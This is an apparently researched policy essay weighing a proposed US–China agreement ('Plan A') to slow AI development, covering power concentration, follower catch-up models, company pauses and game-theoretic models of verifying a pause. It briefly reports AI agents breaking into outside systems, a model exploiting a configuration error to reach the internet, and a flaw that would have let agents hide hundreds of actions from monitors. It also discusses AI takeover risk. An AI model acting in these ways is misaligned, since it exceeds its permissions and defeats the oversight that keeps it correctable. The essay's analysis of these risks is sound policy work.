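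Under Plan A, diffusion would therefore protect people less as the compute overhang grew. Defenders might have months to respond to a rogue system in the early 2030s but, on Davidson's figures, only hours by 2040.

### The worry about strengthening China

Davidson's other main objection, in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that the plan would help China catch up. China would gain a much larger share of the world's compute, and published research would erase the American lead in algorithms. If the agreement then collapsed and neither side destroyed the new data centres, China would enter the race far stronger than it is now. Even if the data centres were destroyed, China would keep what it had learned. Davidson thinks it very plausible that China would end up dominant, given its industrial strength.

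He thinks that would be dire, because a Chinese decisive strategic advantage would probably leave one dictator ruling the world. A policy meant to spread power would then have concentrated it in one person.

Davidson still doesn't think the objection is decisive, because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan lowers the chance of a takeover by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 5. It is then worth adopting unless the dictatorship would be more than four times as bad as the takeover. If it lowers the chance of a takeover by only 4 points, the dictatorship would have to be less than 80% as bad for the plan to be worth adopting. Someone who thinks alignment will be easy will expect a smaller reduction in takeover risk, and so has much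 more reason to worry about China.

Carlsmith complains that people concerned with AI safety have often been unwilling to admit this trade-off. He says an agreement could in principle freeze every country in its present position, but in practice the democracies may lose some or all of their lead through restraint.

One reply is that the eight-month American lead in AI models may be worth less than it seems. The critic of Plan A notes that China already makes more batteries, electricity, industrial robots and humanoid robots than the United States. If the race came to depend on building factories and robots, China might win even without an agreement. The critic is unsure whether the lead in models will grow or shrink.

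Kokotajlo sees a very real chance that the United States would stop being a democracy if it won the AI race. He told Rodriguez and Cox that a president can't use nuclear weapons to win a domestic political struggle, but that superintelligence would be extremely effective in one. Americans comparing Plan A with a race should therefore consider the danger of a dictator at home as well as one in Beijing.

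These replies only partly answer the objection. Davidson would like a version of the plan that better preserves the present balance between the two countries. Slowing the growth of China's share of compute or withholding the most valuable algorithms would help do this. Either change would make the agreement less attractive to China, and withholding algorithms would also reduce the openness meant to prevent abuse in the United States.

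### When restraint concentrates power

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith supports building the ability to slow down but argues that international control could create the kind of power it is meant to prevent. He worries less about domestic regulation. A national regulator can examine several companies' safety cases and approve or reject their models without building any itself, so the companies remain separate and keep competing.

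Rival countries have no neutral regulator to do this job. If an American company asked an international body to approve its next model, the body would have to study the company's most valuable methods, and the American government would assume that Chinese staff were passing them to Beijing. Carlsmith sees strong pressure to solve this problem by centralising. Countries could merge their work into one international project, or one country could gain overwhelming military power and impose the rules on the rest. In either case, the people who decided what was safe would also control the most capable AI.

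Carlsmith thinks inspectors would need frightening powers of surveillance to be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms. Kokotajlo hopes that AI could make such searches less intrusive. A government could send an auditing program to a person's own computer to answer one question, such as whether the person was a terrorist, and then delete itself. This would protect people only if someone other than the government controlled the questions, because a dictator could ask which citizens had criticised him.

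Plan A tries to avoid centralisation by leaving each country to regulate its own companies and by publishing the research. With the methods already public, an international body would have few secrets to leak. But publishing them also gives away the American lead. Carlsmith expects national security officials to find free sharing very hard to accept, especially in the leading country. A government that refused to publish, for fear of China, would be pushed back towards secret joint bodies or military enforcement, and so towards the centralisation the plan tries to avoid.

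A commenter on the critic's review objects more broadly that every plan to spread power has a nearby version that is identical except that the people in charge keep the power for themselves. He argues that if Washington and Beijing can agree on Plan A, they can also agree on it without the privacy rules. One of the plan's authors replied that concentration comes in degrees, and that a group of governments, some of them real democracies, would be far less bad than a single global dictator. He accepted that advanced AI tends to concentrate power and that resisting this would be very hard.

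Carlsmith does not claim that restraint would concentrate power overall, since unrestrained development could do so too and a slowdown might give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses, which make powers expire unless governments renew them. If the whole Plan A agreement expired in 2036, the race could restart with a large overhang, so it would be safer to let particular surveillance powers expire while keeping the limits on AI.

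Astral Codex Ten describes how, by about 2040, governments under Plan A would also hand control of nuclear weapons and similar powers to AI systems that researchers had found to be fully aligned. People would still make ordinary policy, but the AI systems would refuse a leader who tried to use the weapons in a coup. This could protect democracy if the researchers were right about the systems, but if someone had secretly made the systems loyal to them, that person would control the weapons.

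### Decentralised technology instead of a pause

The Intelligence Curse starts from the same fear as Plan A but rejects pauses and centralised control. The curse is that governments and companies have less reason to care about people once AI can replace their labour. Redistribution alone would leave people with what the essay calls borrowed power, which others could take back. It argues that people should have power they own, through skills, data and businesses that others still need.

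Its programme begins with defences against disasters that could give governments a reason to lock AI down. Companies that make DNA would screen orders for dangerous sequences, cities would test wastewater for new diseases, and ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems would kill germs in the air. Developers would then favour tools that help workers over agents that replace them. Small businesses could use their local knowledge to adapt models and run them on their own chips. In the longer term, each person might have an AI agent that reflected their judgement and tastes and earned money for them.

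Price matters as well as capability. The essay imagines an AI system that can do most of a skilled job for $20,000 a year. An employer would save money by replacing a worker with it, but few workers could afford to buy one to start a competing business. Open-weight models would lower the price, but Plan A would ban the advanced ones and rely instead on competition between licensed suppliers.

The essay's approach needs no treaty with China and gives no government the power to shut down the world's data centres. It also spreads some ownership and practical control, whereas Plan A mainly spreads access and income. Its weakness is that it needs time. The essay's forecast was that almost seven years would pass before AI could complete month-long tasks with 80% accuracy, leaving at least a few years in which people and AI would work best together. The September paper on automated research tentatively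 projects that AI will complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. The two forecasts use different tests, but if the September projection is roughly right, people may have too little time to build up businesses and skills before AI can replace them.

A slowdown could provide that time, so the essay's tools and Plan A's limits could work together. They conflict only over open weights, because nobody can stop users from misusing a model they fully control.

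### Two equal blocs or ten unequal ones

Ten centres of power may not be safer than two. Suppose one world has two blocs with half of all compute each, and another has ten blocs. The two largest of the ten have 35% and 20%, as the United States and China do in Plan A's 2040, and the other eight divide the remaining 45%. Suppose also that any bloc with enough compute to attempt an explosion has an independent 1% chance of doing so each year.

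| | Two equal blocs | Ten unequal blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the world's compute (%) | 50, 50 | 35, 20, 12, 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2, 2 |
| Blocs needed to control more than half | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of an attempt within ten years, if it takes 10% of all compute | 18% | 26% |
| Chance of an attempt within ten years, if it takes 2% of all compute | 18% | 63% |

In the ten-bloc world, the two largest blocs together control 55% of the compute, so they could overrule the other eight in a vote weighted by compute. In the two-bloc world, each side needs the other's consent to act.

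With ten blocs, an attempt is also more likely, especially once it takes only a small share of the world's compute, but more blocs could respond to it. Suppose that in the two-bloc world the only rival has a 50% chance of stopping an attempt. The chance that at least one attempt goes unstopped over ten years is then about 10%. If each of nine rivals has an independent 20% chance of stopping an attempt, the chance that at least one of them stops it is 87%. The chance that at least one attempt goes unstopped over ten years is then only about 13%, even if all ten blocs have enough compute to try.

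The nine might not act independently, though. They could all rely on the same faulty evidence, or each could leave the burden of acting to another. If their combined chance of stopping each attempt fell to 50%, the danger would rise to about 39%. Ten blocs can be as safe as two only if several of them can and will act without waiting for the largest two. Until governments know that this condition holds, they have good reason to spread access and income faster than the ability to build frontier models.

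The number of blocs also doesn't show how each one is governed. Two blocs that each had free elections, independent courts and five competing AI companies would spread power among far more people than ten dictatorships that each had one state laboratory.

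## Whether slowing alone helps less careful rivals

Plan A would slow the United States and China together. Until the two countries agree to that, a company or country that wants to slow down has to do it alone, and many people argue that this would only help its rivals. They make four claims: the rivals will not slow down, they will catch up, they are less careful, and the outcome depends on who is ahead.

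These claims may be true of companies but not of countries, or the reverse. If Anthropic slows down alone, OpenAI or Google could overtake it. If an American law slows all three, none of them gains on the others, but China might gain on all of them.

### Who makes the argument

In Washington, the argument is mostly about China. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the United States "only six to nine months ahead of China" and concluded that every month counts, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold AI companies accountable for what they build, but also thought it important to stay ahead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’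 is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports both remarks.

Some people who want a slowdown accept much of the argument that slowing alone helps less careful rivals. Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". He argued that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Qian quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and disputes how people use it.

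The same reasoning applies to companies. According to Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a laboratory that slows alone gives up its position, although all laboratories would gain if they slowed together. Their customers will need years to absorb what present models can do, so racing brings each company diminishing returns as data centres become more expensive. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

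### What happened when companies paused

Anthropic removed its pledge to pause in February 2026. Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some training after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any work that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could restart, which it says caused great cost and delays. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, stayed on hold while smaller runs and work on products continued. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing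 or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry that month to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But the AI companies had no formal agreement not to overtake one another.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, and OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company also shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

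On 30 November Amodei announced a delay that no incident had prompted. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model (the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large dataset) from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continue, which will make up for part of the lost time.

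It's hard to tell how much this slows Anthropic. Qian cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining would use about 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, against 55% for later training. Most of Anthropic's chips can therefore stay in use during the delay. But later training of a new model can't begin until pretraining has produced it, so the next generation should still arrive later.

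Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the original start date and won't see the new one, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. The blogger still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's proposals, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, the month of OpenAI's second pause, and two more models in November. Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people, but UA.News mentions no matching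 delay.

This supports the claim that competitors won't stop just because one company does, but it is poor evidence that they gain much from that company's pause. Google must have done most of the work on its autumn models before Anthropic's delay began, and OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks. If the six-week delay makes Anthropic lose its place, that will show in 2027, when its next model comes out late.

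### How quickly a follower catches up

A four-month stop would erase a four-month lead only if the follower kept moving just as fast without the leader. A follower that copies the leader's work slows down as it runs out of things to copy.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. It starts with a gap of four months, the low end of the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight months. The other numbers are invented. Let g be the gap, measured in months of the leader's normal progress, and let it change each month by

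a − r − d × g

where a is the leader's speed, r is the speed of the follower's own research, and d is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. Suppose a = 1, r = 0.4, d = 0.15 and g = 4. The follower then gets 0.4 from its own research and 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 from copying. It moves exactly as fast as the leader, so the gap stays at four months.

If the leader halves its speed, the gap shrinks to about 0.7 months (0.1 ÷ 0.15), at which point copying adds only 0.1, but the follower never overtakes the leader.

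If the leader stops, the follower catches up after about six months (ln(1 + 0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ 0.15 = 6.1). It then has nobody left to copy and continues at 0.4 of the old speed. A year after the stop, the follower leads, but it is only 2.4 months past the point where the leader stopped. If nobody had stopped, the leader would have been 12 months past that point, so the most advanced AI in the world is much weaker than it would have been.

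The result depends on how much of its progress the follower makes independently. In each row below, the follower starts four months behind and would keep pace with a leader running at full speed.

| Follower's own speed (r) | Copying rate (d) | If the leader stops | If the leader halves its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | Level after 8 months | Gap settles at 1.5 months |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | Level after 6 months | Gap settles at 0.7 months |
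| 0.8 | 0.05 | Level after 4.5 months | Level after 10 months |
| 1.0 | 0 | Level after 4 months | Level after 8 months |

Competing American companies probably belong near the bottom of the table. Google and OpenAI have large stocks of chips and do a great deal of original research, so neither needs to copy Anthropic. A company that slows down alone for long would therefore probably lose its lead. China is nearer the top because it has far fewer chips and copies more.

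*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an equation of the same form to prove that if the follower relies partly on copying, a leader who halts stays ahead for longer than its raw lead. The AI Futures Project expects a halted leader to stay ahead for about 12 months. For a six-month lead to last that long, copying would have to supply about four-fifths of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured that share directly.

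### How far behind China is

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI findings cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. This probably understates the American lead because Epoch AI dates models by their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, making the gap about nine months.

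Other estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, and Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. In September the software organisation Mozilla put open-weight models, many of them Chinese, three to six months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware says the gap could grow to nine months. The United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in other Asian countries, and the developer Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases as a result.

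If the gap is seven months and the follower still gets 60% of its speed from copying, the times in the illustration grow in proportion. The United States could then stop completely for nearly 11 months before China caught up.

China would be further behind in AI if it could not build on American work. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, closes about half of that gap. Chinese companies also benefit from published ideas, stolen secrets and training data that gets cheaper after a few months. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind one another.

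Some politicians and commentators expect China to catch up for other reasons, such as its supply of engineers and electricity. Qian thinks these matter little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but extra power can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

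### Whether slowing the United States would slow China

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the most effective way to slow Chinese AI may be for the United States to slow its own. He said Chinese companies could see that Anthropic's heavy bet on coding agents was paying off, so they made the same bet. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence services have thoroughly penetrated the American companies, though he admits there is little public information about this.

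The illustration supports him in the long run, because when the leader halves its speed, the follower eventually moves at half speed too. But the follower slows gradually, since it can still copy advances the leader has already made. In the first year, the leader makes six months of progress and the follower almost nine, where each would otherwise have made twelve. The follower has slowed by about a quarter, and the gap has shrunk from four months to 1.2.

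Kokotajlo suggests that American companies should use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this would shorten the American lead. If a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, each halving of it shortens the lead by about 3.3 months. Going from 50% to 20% is a 2.5-fold cut, which would shorten the lead by about 4.3 months, to 8.7. If Chinese companies still closed half of the gap by copying, the lead would be about four months instead of six and a half. The AI Futures Project's stricter proposal, with 5% for capabilities, is a tenfold cut and would leave a lead of about one month after copying. These estimates assume that Chinese companies keep dividing their compute as they do now, and they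 ignore anything that either side learns from published safety research.

ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on compute would erase much of the United States' lead, but probably not all of it.

If a rule only delayed releases, so that American companies released each new model six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk expects the true American lead to stay about the same or even grow. But the rule wouldn't slow an intelligence explosion, because companies could still use their unreleased models for research. It would also widen the gap between what companies use internally and what they sell, which the AI Futures Project wants to limit.

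American companies are trying to make copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data lost to distillation by 90% to 99%. But it expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and a company that uses a model for coding can still see every file the model edits and every test it runs. ChinaTalk thinks coding is where China has copied most, which is worrying because AI research is largely software work.

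If the safeguards cut the copying rate in the illustration from 0.15 to 0.05 and the leader kept going at full speed, the gap would grow from four months to about 7.6 months after a year and eventually approach twelve. A leader twelve months ahead could stop for about a year and a half before losing its lead. With less copying, an American slowdown would have less effect on China's speed, but the larger lead would more than make up for that.

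### Whether the rivals are less careful

There is less evidence for this claim than for the others. ChinaTalk cites signs that Chinese companies rush their models out, and most of the leading ones let anyone download their best models. Open release spreads the risk of misuse, but it is little evidence about the risk of losing control of a model during development. A company that keeps its most capable system to itself for months and uses it to build the next one may be taking a greater risk out of public view.

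The American record is also mixed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. In October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. It counts in OpenAI's favour that it paused and let outsiders look, but rivals that gained ground during the pause weren't necessarily less careful.

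Safety practices can also spread from one company to another. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but points out that a company in second place could also set such an example. If that is right, a careful company loses less by slowing down than Anthropic's strategy might suggest.

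### How much it matters who leads

If the main danger is an AI that nobody can control, how carefully the developer works and how much time it has matter far more than which country it is in. Someone more afraid of a dictatorship will care much more about who wins, which is why Davidson worries that Plan A would strengthen China.

An example with invented numbers shows how these fears affect the decision. Suppose a leader who races has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. Slowing down lowers that chance but may let a rival finish first. The table shows how likely the rival's victory would have to be before slowing down did more harm than good.

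| Chance of disaster if the rival wins | Slowing cuts the leader's risk to 20% | Slowing cuts it to 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Slowing always helps | Slowing always helps |
| 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 25% | 8% |

If the rival is no more dangerous than a leader who races, slowing down does not raise the risk of disaster, even if the rival wins. The bottom row applies to anyone who regards the rival's victory as a disaster in itself, and there even a modest chance of losing can outweigh the benefit of slowing down. If the extra time removes only five percentage points of risk, slowing down is worthwhile only if it adds little to the leader's chance of losing. In the table, a leader who races is certain to win, which somewhat favours racing.

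Staying ahead also doesn't stop the follower from getting dangerous AI. If China is six or seven months behind, it will have a system as capable as today's best American model by the middle of next year. 80,000 Hours makes this point about Claude Mythos, the first model to raise serious national security concerns. A slowdown that also held China back would give others more time to prepare for such a system, even if the American lead shrank.

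### Spending a lead on safety

Amodei's limit on pacing implies that a leader could slow down only as far as its lead allows and use the time for safety. In October he wrote that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic's lead was still large enough to allow the delay. One of its later models, Claude Fable 5.2, leads a widely used index of public models with 65 points, while the best Chinese model has 47, according to Tom's Hardware.

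A leader can use up most of its lead only once. In the illustration, a leader who moves at half speed for a year has 1.2 months of its lead left. If it then finds a serious danger and stops, the follower catches up in about two and a half months, compared with six at the start. A lead is therefore most useful in felipecalerof's critical window, shortly before AI becomes dangerous, but a company that waits until then to slow down may find that a rival has already caught up.

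There is also no agreement on how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted the United States to get further ahead before slowing down how big the lead should be, and none could name a figure. She argues that fear of China has more to do with anxiety than with measured capability, so officials may always want a larger lead. Trying to get further ahead also means speeding up, perhaps with the same automated research that a slowdown is meant to restrain. Blocking distillation and enforcing export controls could extend the lead without speeding up.

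### Promises that depend on others

A company can promise to slow down if its rivals do. It gives up nothing while they race, and the promise assures them that slowing down would not leave them exposed. Anthropic's first such pledge applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches says Anthropic would never have to keep it, because some rival would always refuse.

Requiring every company to join makes an agreement less likely. If five companies each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree is 33%, but the chance that at least four would is 74%. Companies could therefore promise to slow down once most of their close competitors had joined, and accept the risk from a distant follower for a while. They would also have to define slowing down. Anthropic's delay in pretraining and OpenAI's hold on large reinforcement learning runs affect different stages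 of development, so each company could claim to have done its part while doubting that the other had.

Companies also need a way to check whether the condition has been met. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's could confirm a training delay without revealing how the model works. Until evaluators do this at every leading company, a company that promises to match a rival's pause has to rely on the rival's own claim that it has paused.

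The July open letter from AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", appealed to the US government instead. Amodei also turned to the government in his November essay, which calls for federal law because he doesn't expect voluntary measures to bind every company. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones, and he wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

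Such a wait has the most effect when progress is fast, as does the nine-month delay that the AI Futures Project suggests. If each generation takes 90 days to develop, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 16% longer, and a wait of 60 to 90 days makes it 67% to 100% longer. If automation cuts development to 30 days, a wait of 60 to 90 days makes the cycle three to four times as long. These figures assume that companies can't do useful work on the next model during the wait, though they could keep using the previous one.

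### Domestic rules first

A national law removes much of the problem between American companies, because each knows that its domestic competitors must obey the law too. Kokotajlo now thinks Plan A should have started with such a law. Rodriguez and Cox summarise his revised view as regulating at home first, then inviting China to match the rules. If China raced ahead recklessly instead, the United States would try to negotiate an agreement like Plan A.

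Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the original plan conceded too much by assuming that Americans would accept limits only if China did. Many Americans already want AI regulated, whatever other countries do. A rule on how companies divide their compute would need few officials to enforce. It would also leave more compute for customers, so prices might fall. Kokotajlo calls these ideas tentative, and his team had not worked them out in detail at the time of the interview.

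Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let the current leaders shut out everyone else. A limit that applied only above a high level of research compute would exempt most start-ups, but the largest companies would still have a strong interest in how Congress wrote it.

The type of rule matters even more if China keeps racing. In Gan's simulations, a cap on each company's monthly risk and a delay before it can use new models for research both make the American companies safer but raise total world risk. They slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable and the follower can catch up. Reserving a fixed share of compute for customers spreads the delay more evenly over time. If the United States acts alone, this favours starting with Kokotajlo's division of compute rather than Amodei's waiting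 period or the risk cap that the AI Futures Project would prefer. However, the simulations use assumed numbers, and a government could change its rules if the gap began to close.

An invitation to China might also fail. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders are more likely to want an agreement once they realise they can't catch up. An American slowdown that narrowed the gap could weaken that motive. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed saw little difference between Americans who want to slow down and those who don't, because they thought both groups wanted to contain China. Chinese leaders who share that view might treat American restraint as a chance to gain ground.

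The United States could limit that danger by making its first slowdown modest and easy to reverse. It could limit the share of compute that companies use for AI research, since a company can move chips back to research far more quickly than a rival can build new ones. The government could publish how small the US lead would have to get before it relaxed the rule, and offer to tighten the rule if China adopted a similar one. It would then learn how Chinese companies respond to a US slowdown while the United States still had most of its lead.

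## Whether an agreement could be reached and kept

Unless China slows down too, the United States can hold back only as long as it keeps its lead. In Plan A's scenario, the two governments sign an agreement in 2029. Each would have to prefer the agreement to a race when it signed and for more than ten years afterwards, including under later leaders who had not negotiated it.

### Why each government might sign

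The United States would give up more because it is ahead, but its best reason to sign is that it could win the race and then lose control of the AI it had built. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a country's own nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to go off by accident, but that under present conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who made them. A president who agreed with him would want a slower pace even if it meant a smaller lead.

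Astral Codex Ten expects Chinese leaders to share the American worries about speed, disruption and extinction. They would also be losing the race, so a tie enforced by inspectors would be better for them than no agreement. One of Plan A's authors argues in the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the plan, that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want an agreement. If China caught up, its motive would therefore weaken and America's would grow.

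Each government also has to worry about what the other might achieve in secret. Companies can keep their best models internal for months, so a government might learn of a breakthrough only after its rival had used it. Inspectors could give governments earlier and better evidence than spies can.

### Why either might refuse

The United States and China could face a common danger and still disagree about who keeps the lead. Friedman points out that Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. But an agreement that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment.

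Whether any terms could satisfy both governments depends on how dangerous they think a race would be. Suppose American leaders expect a race to give them 70% of the power that AI brings, and Chinese leaders expect to get 50%. These shares add up to 120%, so no agreement can give both sides what they expect to win. Now suppose both also believe that a race has a 40% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves them with nothing. Racing is then worth 42% to the United States and 30% to China, so an agreement could give each side that much and still have 28 percentage points to divide. If both put the chance of catastrophe at only 10%, racing is worth 63% and 45%, which adds up to more than 100% again. In this invented example, which assumes that both governments make the same estimate and that an agreement carries no risk, terms can satisfy both only if they put the chance of catastrophe above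 about 17%.

Plan A predicts that Chinese leaders will take superintelligence more seriously once the stakes become evident. Friedman replies that they might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI of their own to an international system that exposed their research, limited their armed forces and loosened the Communist Party's control. They may also not think they are losing. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, China treats AI as a means to other ends, and its leading developers care less about human-level general AI than American ones do. According to the critical review, a confident, rising country is unlikely to decide within a few years that only one of the most invasive agreements in history could save it.

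Some Americans would distrust a Chinese offer. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China gains by slowing everyone else's AI development while it tries to speed up its own. An official who believes this will see Chinese interest in an agreement as a reason to refuse.

Each government would also have trouble doing what it had promised. An American president can't reorganise private data centres without Congress, and the owners could challenge the changes in court. Friedman thinks China could direct its companies more easily but is poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of work linked to its military. He says Plan A in effect assumes that each country has the other's strengths.

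A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate. Deep Cuts' *Future formats of nuclear arms control* notes that an executive agreement, which the United States used for part of the SALT I arms deal with the Soviet Union, needs only a simple majority in both houses of Congress. But a later president could abandon an executive agreement more easily than a treaty.

Finally, a government might be tempted to destroy a rival's data centres for reasons unrelated to an intelligence explosion. In one scenario from the critical review, China notices that its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does, and destroys both countries' compute to gain an advantage. Chinese leaders might also fear that an unstable American president would destroy the compute on impulse. Both governments would be accepting a definite new danger to reduce one they found vague.

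### The authors' own odds

Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Friedman reports that individual authors' estimates run from 3 to 15%, perhaps because those estimates are for Plan A alone.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, since one loaded chamber in six gives a chance of about 17%. On these figures, the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A and also avoid catastrophe is 4 to 17%.

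The authors recommend an agreement despite its low odds of adoption because they think every alternative is worse. Those odds are a reason to work first on the parts that would be useful even without a full agreement, such as chip tracking and monitoring equipment.

### Gan's model of a pause

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks when two rival governments would choose a pause and then keep to it. In his main example, the follower is six months behind the leader and the pause is meant to last 36 months. Both governments value the possible outcomes the same way.

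| Outcome | Value to a country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

In these values, a country gets 1 point for surviving, and the two countries share 4 points for control over AI. An equal split gives each country 3 points in total. If both pause, each has a 90% chance of keeping its 3 points and loses 0.2 points for the delay, which gives 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, the chance of survival falls to 60% and each loses 0.8 points for development, which gives 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

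Joining the agreement is voluntary. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and if the follower refuses, both race. Since pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing to each government, neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5.

After signing, each government decides whether to advance secretly. A government that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and otherwise ends up in a race worth 1.0. A 32% chance of being discovered in time is enough to remove the temptation, because cheating is then worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying.

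A threat of retaliation can sustain an agreement only if the injured country would carry it out. In Gan's model, that country would retaliate by restarting its own AI development. The threat is credible because racing is worth 1.0 to the country and waiting only 0.6.

The injured country has to respond before the cheater catches up. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to do so. But compute keeps doubling every six months while capabilities stand still, so a follower that began cheating in month 24 would have 16 times as many chips as at the start and would need only 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries would look the same, but there would be less than half as much time to discover the cheating and react. To keep a 32% chance of discovery in that shorter time, inspections would have to be more intensive, which costs more.

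| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to draw level | Monitoring cost to each country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the value falls below 1.0 and both governments would rather race than pay for the inspectors, even though neither has cheated.

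If both countries promise to do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it, a catastrophe during the pause becomes less likely. Gan estimates that this would extend cooperation to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would prevent an agreement from starting. If a government needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, cooperation would last only until month 10.9.

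### What the limits depend on

Gan calls these dates illustrations and has no evidence for the values he assigns to survival and control. The results change greatly with the assumed danger. In his main example, a race has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe. When he uses the risks from his simulations, where the chance is 80%, cooperation lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that the injured country would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible. If he instead assumes that full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the gain from pausing is so small that cooperation ends almost at once.

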